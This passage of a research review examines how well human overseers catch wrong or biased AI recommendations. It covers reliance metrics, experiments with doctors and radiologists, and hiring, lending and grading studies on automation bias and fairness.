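If officers could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones, adjusting the threshold would not help. If they rejected 85 of the 1,000 recommendations at random, about 8.5 of those would be wrong and 76.5 right, and accuracy would fall to 83.2%. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that overseers without this ability can never be expected to beat an AI that is better than chance, however often they override it.

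Real impressions may not follow two bell curves. The formulas also fail if officers reject all or none of the recommendations of one kind, because *z* is then infinite. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used these measures on language models that check other models' work, applied a standard correction. The usual form of this correction adds half a case to each of the four counts.

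People also judge the case and the advice at the same time, which complicates the results. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an analyst whose system suggests a match, highlights evidence for it and shows a high confidence score. The suggestion can change how much evidence the analyst considers enough. A loan officer might also approve nearly everyone, and would then seem to trust the AI when it recommends approval and distrust it when it recommends refusal. Calculating *d′* and *c* separately for approvals and refusals would reveal this pattern.

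### Measures that need a first judgement

Like the bank's log, the four-cell table doesn't show what the officers would have decided without the AI. In the example, they rejected 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations. Suppose they would have judged 50 of those 100 cases correctly on their own, including all 40 they rejected. Then they kept their right answer 80% of the time, and their main weakness is that they find the cases hard. If they would have judged 80 correctly, again including those 40, they gave up a right answer half the time, and their main weakness is deference to the AI. Training in credit assessment might help with hard cases, but it is less obvious that it would stop the officers from deferring to the AI.

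Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the before-and-after design to measure this directly, and calculate two rates:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

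Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on. Perfect reliance would score 100% on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time. People who saw only the AI's answer had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. For people who also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. The highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice (p = 0.05), but it had no clear effect on how well they resisted bad advice (p = 0.54). A single figure for how often people followed the AI would not have separated these two effects. Final accuracy with the highlighting was only 56.3%, not significantly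 better than the accuracy of people working alone.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies. Ten used this approach, ten compared only the final decision with the advice, and two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. If someone drops a wrong first answer for the AI's right one, most researchers would call that appropriate reliance, but under the third scheme it is "beneficial over-reliance". Readers who compare rates of over-reliance across studies therefore need to check which cases each study counted.

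If overseers don't record a first judgement, researchers can use a control group, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). Suppose 30% of officers without the AI refuse a good applicant, but only 18% refuse the same applicant when the AI recommends approval. The AI could have changed 30% of the decisions and changed 12%, so the estimated rate of accepting its advice is 12/30, or 40%. Repeating this for cases where the AI is wrong gives the rate of accepting bad advice. The method works only for groups, since it doesn't show which officers changed their minds.

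### Following the AI too often or in the wrong cases

In the original loan example, the officers made 60 errors by accepting wrong advice and 45 by rejecting right advice, which looks mainly like over-reliance, but they would have done better by accepting all the advice, which suggests that they relied on the AI too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found contradictions of this kind in published research and resolves them by separating how often people follow the AI from which cases they follow it in.

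Their framework covers only cases where the person's first judgement differs from the AI's recommendation. It defines the reliance level as the share of these cases in which the person follows the AI. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right.

In a hypothetical example, the officers and the AI disagree on 100 applications. Fifty applicants have long credit histories, and the AI judges 45 of them correctly. The other 50 have short histories, and the AI judges only 15 of them correctly. The officers follow the AI for 40 of the applicants with long histories and 20 of those with short ones. Within each group, they do no better than chance at choosing when to follow it.

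| Way of deciding | Expected right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
| Follow the AI for long histories and the officer for short ones | 80 |
| Follow the AI 60 times, choosing the cases as well as possible | 76 |
| What the officers did | 64 |

The best fixed rule, always following the AI, gets 60 decisions right, and the ideal decision-maker gets 80. The officers fall 16 short of the ideal. They lose four by following the AI 60 times instead of 50, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 12 by following it for the wrong applicants, which they call discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 20 correct decisions that good judgement could add, giving 0.2 and 0.6. Telling these officers to follow the AI less would recover at most four decisions, but teaching them to check the length of the credit history could recover far more.

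Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would do barely better than someone who always followed it. We can't learn much from a study like that about whether people can add anything.

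The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different. If researchers treat each case as unique, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows all the answers, and people look worse by comparison than they should. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, and their conclusions held.

### Fairness, time and confidence

Average accuracy can rise without improving for every group. EDPS counts promoting fairness as part of effective oversight, so a test should also break the results down by group. In the earlier example, where the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, it might make 100 errors in each of two groups of 500 applicants. If the officers catch 60 errors in one group and 20 in the other, and make 20 mistaken overrides in each, overall accuracy still rises to 84%. But it rises from 80% to 88% in the first group and stays at 80% in the second,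 so review creates an eight-point gap that the AI alone did not have.

Errors are only one measure of fairness. Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection theory can also measure how well overseers spot unfair outputs, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Some standards conflict. If 90% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 70% in another, a lender that approves exactly the people who would repay will approve the groups at different rates. To approve both groups at the same rate, it would have to make mistakes in at least one. An overseer could therefore score well by one standard and badly by the other. For some decisions, there is also no agreed right answer.

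Decision time shows how much work oversight takes. If each review takes five minutes, 1,000 reviews take about 83 hours. With the 80% AI, the bank gains 40 right decisions, or about one for every two hours of work. With the 90% AI, the same 83 hours of review leave it with five fewer right decisions. Gaube and colleagues treat efficiency as a possible secondary goal of oversight, behind reducing harm. Time alone is a poor sign of quality, since an officer can spend ten minutes on a file without looking at the incorrect entry.

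Confidence ratings help indicate whether overseers know when they need a second opinion. An officer who feels less sure about the cases they are likely to get wrong can pass those cases to a colleague. But confidence can also fall for the wrong reasons. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer. As the AI got worse, they became less confident in these first judgements, although the judgements were no less accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves instead of the machine. Accuracy figures alone would not show this loss of confidence, which might make overseers defer to the AI more easily later.

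### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

How much overseers say they trust an AI doesn't closely match how they behave, though asking them takes much less work than seeding errors and scoring decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the advice.

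People who are short of time or unsure of themselves can follow advice they don't trust, and people can trust a system in general while rejecting a particular recommendation. Even a perfect correlation between trust and acceptance would not show that oversight works, because acceptance rates are as ambiguous as override rates. Among the doctors listening to heart sounds, the average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 while the AI went from 90% right to always wrong, so a hospital that relied on those ratings would have had little warning that the system had failed.

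## Do doctors catch wrong advice from medical AI?

Doctors catch some of a medical AI's mistakes and miss many. In some experiments, wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. They also reject good advice, sometimes so often that the AI would have done better alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from recorded, written or simulated cases, in which a missed error could not harm a patient.

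### A heart-sound AI that gradually failed

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues tested whether people notice that an AI is breaking down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians (who practise under supervision) and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal and could listen to them as often as they liked. The screen showed the patient's age group and sex, two visual displays of the sound, and the AI's classification.

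The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them, chosen at random, classified each recording before seeing the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The accuracy of these first answers held steady, so the decline probably came from the AI's bad advice and not from harder recordings. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so participants could have scored 100% by contradicting it every time, but they accepted about 42% of its verdicts.

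Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Yet participants had overridden more than half of the AI's verdicts in the last block, so many of them seem to have treated each disagreement as a one-off. A doctor who does this may protect one patient but leave a faulty system in use for the next. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect such faults because they can track results across many patients.

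The researchers had expected judging first, a form of cognitive forcing, to help people resist bad advice, but it didn't. In the last block, participants who judged first averaged 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict at the start. Those who judged first had often reached the right answer alone and then given it up. The 13-point gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because with 24 people per group and ten recordings each, its margin of error is about 14 points either way. The difference between the groups changed over the four blocks by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.04), but not in the direction the researchers had predicted. In other tasks, judging first has reduced agreement with the AI, as it did among the veterinary radiologists.

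Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the design. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although the steady accuracy of the first answers counts against this. The drop to 0% and the mismatched displays began together, so nobody can tell which produced the results in the last block. Real malfunctions may also be subtler or come and go. The researchers found that experience made no difference, but with only 11 experienced doctors in the group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

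### How radiologists weighed the AI against their own reading

The 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave a probability that each condition was present, whereas the heart-sound participants could only accept or reject a verdict. These probabilities allowed the researchers to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave the AI. The researchers tested all four combinations of showing or hiding the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history.

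The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by how well each separated patients with a condition from those without it. Most of the radiologists would therefore have improved by copying its predictions. When they could see those predictions, their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between their probabilities and the diagnostic standard by 4%.

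The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain but harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Extra information should never make someone worse off on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment incorrectly.

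The researchers looked for those mistakes with a model that works in odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds with the AI = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log odds without the AI

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own judgement, and would assess the strength of the AI's evidence given what they already knew. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect". In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even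 though both came from the same X-ray.

Here is an invented example of how these mistakes interact. A condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the probability at 50%. The AI then predicts 30%. That is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will, under the estimated weights, move from 50% up to 59%. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's, so the radiologist should probably move down. Underweighting the AI limits the error here, because a radiologist who made the same mistake but gave the AI full weight would move to 79%.

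This makes it hard to describe the radiologists as trusting the AI too much or too little. If they gave it more weight, they would benefit more from its confident predictions but might make larger mistakes when its predictions were uncertain. Given how the radiologists behaved, the researchers calculate that most cases would be better left to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with the AI's prediction.

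Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. The radiologists were about as accurate as the doctors who had originally read the same X-rays, and offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. They had also seen 50 examples of the AI's output before they began.

### Wrong answers from language models

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis in fluent prose, with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Experiments have shown, though, that wrong answers of this kind can mislead doctors.

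In the trial in Pakistan, some of the 44 doctors received deliberately flawed advice from ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group that received unaltered advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult other resources and were free to ignore ChatGPT, although about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

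After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. The advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if those errors did no harm in the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 37 points. The training evidently didn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether it helped.

The same team then tested a way to reduce the damage in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. The ratings were the average of three other language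 models' assessments.

Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may have encouraged them to check more carefully, but they also gave them new information about which answers were wrong. A doctor could have benefited just by following the traffic-light ratings, in which case the other models detected many of the errors. Every doctor in this trial received some flawed advice, so the trial can't show how much of the harm from that advice remained.

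In the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, an assistant built on GPT-4o made a wrong main suggestion in 98 of 260 consultations. These errors arose because the cases were hard, not because anyone planted them. The wrong suggestions may have misled some doctors, but doctors as a group did better with the assistant. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. Their first choice was right in 57.0% with it and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

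The gain of 12 points in top-three accuracy is harder to apply to a real clinic. The doctors could not consult anything else during the simulation, so the study compared using the assistant with relying on memory alone. Their accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by eight in the easiest quarter. The fall might mean that the assistant distracts doctors from diagnoses they would otherwise get right. However, the researchers classified cases as hard or easy by how doctors without the assistant had performed on them. Some cases will have looked hard because those doctors were unlucky, and the other group would tend to do better on them even if the assistant did nothing.

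### Tumour cells and narrowed heart valves

A wrong number from an AI can also move a doctor's estimate partway towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, saw an AI's estimate for each image. The AI was a working system with naturally occurring errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

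The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used the AI. They gave its figure almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate (0.44 against 0.55). The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a type of DNA test. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 29 moved to the correct side in line with its advice, and 38 moved to the wrong side. So the AI made the percentages more accurate on average, but these changes made the yes-or-no decision that depends on them wrong slightly more often than they corrected it.

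Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of 7%, which is within the range of 6% to 11% found in earlier medical research. The rate among experts who were right and then saw wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 include estimates for which the AI was right and estimates that the expert had already got wrong. However, some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. An expert who estimated 27% the first time might have said 23% two weeks later anyway, and the experiment had no second round without advice to measure how often that happens.

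The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They made 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those estimates was 28 percentage points with it, compared with 19 without. They also relied more on the AI under time pressure. A countdown imperfectly imitates a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from a pile of waiting samples.

Cardiologists in another experiment made the opposite mistake and sometimes rejected correct advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested five cardiologists on 200 heart ultrasound scans. Half of the scans came from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve, and the AI flagged all 100 of these. It also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases. None of the cardiologists consistently accepted the AI's advice,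 and they missed about 16% of the severe cases with it, compared with about 21% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The cardiologists became faster with the AI, taking 4.5 minutes per scan instead of six, which might help with the hospital's workload. But most of the missed diagnoses were in patients whose measurements give conflicting signs of severity. The cardiologists' detection rate for these patients rose only from 66% to 72%, although the AI had flagged every one.

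The study had only five readers, all from one hospital, so one person could change the result. When the researchers left out a cardiologist whose accuracy had not improved, the overall gain became statistically significant, but they chose to do this after seeing the data. Some of the researchers had also developed the AI. They defined severity partly by the kinds of measurement the AI uses, which may have made the AI look better than it would against an independent test.

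### Earlier experiments with planted errors

The largest effects of wrong advice appear in mammography. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who assigned mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious an image is. A simulated AI suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten cases were meant to build trust in the AI, and its suggestions were wrong for 12 of the next 40.

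According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without suggestions. Adjacent categories can be hard to tell apart, so radiologists may more easily accept a suggestion that is slightly off.

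Wrong advice may mislead doctors partly by changing where they look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation of automation bias as a problem of attention.

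Jabbour and colleagues used written cases to study AI errors that follow a pattern. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on language models and urological images, reports that clinicians in their study became significantly less accurate when the AI was deliberately biased against patients who were, for example, elderly or obese. Such errors are in principle easier to catch than random ones, because a doctor who spots the pattern can anticipate the next mistake. The clinicians evidently did not spot it often enough to protect their accuracy.

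### Does experience protect doctors?

The experiments differ widely in who took part and how often the AI was wrong:

| Experiment | Who decided | How often the AI was wrong | What the results suggest about experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 doctors and final-year students | 10%, rising to 100% | No effect found |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | Gave probabilities, so no single error rate | Did not reliably predict who benefited |
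| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | 38% of consultations | Not tested, but doctors who did worse alone gained more |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half of images | More experience, less reliance |
| Playford and colleagues | 5 cardiologists | No severe cases missed, 18 moderate ones flagged | More experienced readers seemed to change less |
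| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | Partial protection |

Most of these error rates are far higher than a hospital would accept in a product. Such frequent errors could make doctors warier than they would be in practice, and the experiments would then understate over-reliance. The heart-sound experiment suggests that people may not become very wary, since most participants didn't notice even when the AI was wrong every time. But they had read that it was 96% accurate, and a warning about frequent errors might have changed the result.

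Some researchers report that experience helps doctors catch wrong AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often than others did. The others may have been better at spotting errors, or they may just have been more willing to reject advice, right or wrong.

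In the mammography experiment, experience seems to have helped radiologists tell right advice from wrong. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones and did just as well when the suggestions were right. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI overall, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that this could lead experts to disregard accurate advice. The more experienced cardiologists may have done so, since they appeared to change their reports least although the AI had correctly flagged every severe case. There were only five cardiologists, however, and the difference was not statistically significant.

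These results are compatible if experience makes doctors more confident in their own judgement. Confident doctors would be more likely to reject the AI's advice, which helps when they are right and the AI is wrong but hurts when they are wrong and the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up analyses of the radiology experiment that support a version of this idea. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from its predictions, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. A hospital that chooses overseers by seniority could therefore miss the people who would use the AI best.

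## Do recruiters, lenders and teachers correct unfair recommendations?

In experiments, recruiters, lenders and teachers leave many unfair recommendations uncorrected, and a biased AI can shift the decisions even of people who mostly ignore it. Unfairness is hard to correct partly because it may not show in any single case. A recommendation to hire a man over a woman with a similar application can be defensible on its own and still be part of a pattern of favouring men.

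### Professionals who knew that the AI was biased

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals correct a biased AI when they choose whom to hire or lend to. They ran the experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so in February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as both job applicants and borrowers. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As borrowers, they received 100 units of experimental money, worth about €4.30, which an imaginary project turned into 300. They could then repay the lender any amount from nothing to the full 300. Because every applicant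 did both tasks, the researchers also knew how rejected applicants would have performed.

The researchers used these results to train a "fair" AI and a "generic" AI for each kind of decision. Both used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire to predict who would be among the top 30%. The generic AI also used gender and nationality, and its grades strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out those two inputs lowered accuracy from just over 91% to 84.5%. Leaving them out also doesn't guarantee fairness, because other inputs, such as income, can carry some of the same information as gender.

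In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Everyone saw the six characteristics that the generic AI used. People with an AI also saw its grades for the characteristics it used, and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

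The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often, but people followed both about equally. Even when the overall grades differed by two steps, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and tossing a coin would have given 50%. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite knowing which one they had. The team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the applicants they chose with the ones the AI recommended:

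| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid on a loan of 100, applicants chosen by lenders | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100, applicants recommended by the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums, applicants chosen by recruiters | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums, applicants recommended by the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals without an AI picked applicants no better than chance. Those with an AI would have done better by following it, but they used it too little to benefit.

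### How people can resist an AI and still absorb its bias

Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, because the professionals gave up money by disregarding advice that was better than their own judgement. Yet the advice still affected whom they chose. Without an AI, the professionals as a group favoured women. According to the conference paper, they showed no such preference with the fair AI and discriminated against women with the generic one.

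The longer report is more cautious about gender, describing the generic AI's gender grades as only marginally influential. The reversal was clear among male professionals but weaker among female ones. The evidence on nationality is stronger and shows that the generic AI made people less likely to choose Italian applicants.

A small influence is enough to produce this result. Suppose recruiters compare 1,000 pairs, each with a man and a woman, and would choose the woman in 520 of them without an AI. Now an AI recommends the man every time, and the recruiters ignore it in 900 pairs and follow it in the other 100. They choose the woman in 468 pairs and the man in 532. They have picked the recommended applicant only 53% of the time, but they now favour men instead of women. The AI has this effect because its bias is always in the same direction; random mistakes would largely cancel out over 1,000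 pairs.

The payment scheme may help explain why people didn't prefer the fair AI. It rewarded them for choosing strong performers, and the generic AI was better at identifying those. Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews, and they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A bank that pays its loan officers only for profitable loans might therefore get the same behaviour, even if it warns them that the score discriminates.

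The task was much simpler than real hiring or lending. It involved five minutes of sums rather than a job, and the professionals could not meet the applicants or ask for more information. In follow-up workshops, some recognised the resemblance to their work but objected to the choice of characteristics and the format of the advice. The professionals never learned how their choices had turned out, so they could not discover that the AI was worth following.

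The AI may also have been less accurate than it appeared. The researchers checked the models by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth had served as the test. They did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, and they acknowledge that their results may therefore overstate how well the models would perform on new people. The professionals chose among applicants from the group used for training, so the gains from following the AI may be overstated too, in which case ignoring it was a smaller mistake than it appears from the table.

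### Biased advice about equally qualified candidates

Americans in an online experiment followed biased hiring advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard responses from people who weren't paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student and cultural associations signalled their race.

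Each participant made a first set of choices without an AI, then three more with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked the CVs. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Without an AI, participants choosing whom to interview for high-status jobs picked mostly White candidates about 49% of the time. When about 74% of the AI's recommendations favoured White candidates, participants did so 75% of the time. When the AI was severely biased, they picked mostly White candidates 90% of the time if it favoured White candidates and 9% of the time if it favoured the other candidates.

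Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, and the 90% figure refers to how often one group got two places. If White candidates get two places 90% of the time, each has a 95% chance of an interview and each equally qualified candidate from the other group has a 55% chance, which is still a very large gap.

None of these choices was an error in the usual sense, because every qualified candidate was a reasonable pick. A participant who used the AI to break a tie would not count as over-reliant in a table of right and wrong recommendations. The harm is visible only when someone totals the choices and compares the groups.

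Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though the sample was not made up of professional recruiters and the jobs were imaginary. Participants always made the choice without an AI before the others, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. In HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, said that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

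HCAMag also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations. The evidence for this is weak. Taking the test first changed how participants' preferences varied with the job's status, but none of the direct comparisons between taking it first and taking it afterwards was statistically significant.

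Several differences could explain why these participants followed biased advice much more closely than the European professionals did. The Americans had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so the AI's advice could decide their choice. The Europeans were comparing applicants who differed in ways they cared about, and some had read a warning that their AI discriminated. The two measures also differ, since choosing two people from the favoured group counts as favouring it even though the third place goes to someone outside it. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

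### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Overseers might also follow biased advice selectively, accepting it when it matches what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023, cited in Gaudeul and colleagues) called this selective adherence. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

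Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias. In a second study, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in a third study, with Dutch civil servants. That study took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made officials more alert to bias.

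Giving more weight to advice that fits other evidence is often sensible. A loan officer who finds several missed payments in a file has good reason to take a low score seriously. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc changed only the teacher's ethnicity so that they could separate this reasoning from prejudice.

The Joint Research Centre's evidence on selective adherence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, and male professionals did move further towards male applicants than female professionals did. But the generic AI's bias against Italians changed the choices of Italian professionals more than those of Germans, the opposite of what selective adherence would predict. People's stated preferences also affected their choices about equally with and without an AI, which somewhat eases a separate worry that prejudiced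 people would use even a fair AI's grades to discriminate more precisely.

A bank could easily miss selective adherence if it looks only at its overall override rate. Suppose its officers reverse 10% of the AI's recommendations to refuse a loan. They might reverse 15% for applicants from one group and 5% for equally creditworthy applicants from another. From the overall rate, the bank could conclude that its officers are willing to challenge the AI without noticing that they do so three times as often for one group as for the other.

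### Teachers correcting a visibly wrong grade

Greek teachers had an easier task, because they could work out the right grade from the information they were given. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers a student exercise in their subject, with a list stating which of the five answers were correct. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. It was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and should have received 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct answer and should have received 2.

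The researchers told a random selection of teachers that a colleague had given the grade and told the rest that an AI had. Each teacher then gave the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far this was from the right grade. The gap would be zero if the teacher fully corrected the error and three points if they left the 5 unchanged.

| Original grade | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted effect of AI label (95% confidence interval) |
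|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh grades, the AI label made the remaining gap 22% larger after adjustment for differences between teachers, such as age, subject and region. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, although the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. The label's effect did differ significantly between harsh and lenient grades. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad, since teachers deferred more to the AI only when its grade was too harsh.

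The label was also a smaller problem than the errors teachers left in the grades. Even when teachers thought a colleague had made the mistake, the average gap was still 46% of the original error for harsh grades and 64% for lenient ones. The suggested grade may have pulled teachers towards 5, but the experiment can't show by how much because it had no group that graded without a suggestion. Some teachers may also have graded on more than the number of correct answers. In their final comments, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as reasons to adjust a grade.

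Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade can make an AI seem competent. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. This explanation is plausible but far from certain, because teachers rated the grader after choosing a grade and may have been justifying their choice. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh, though the gap was smaller than for lenient grades.

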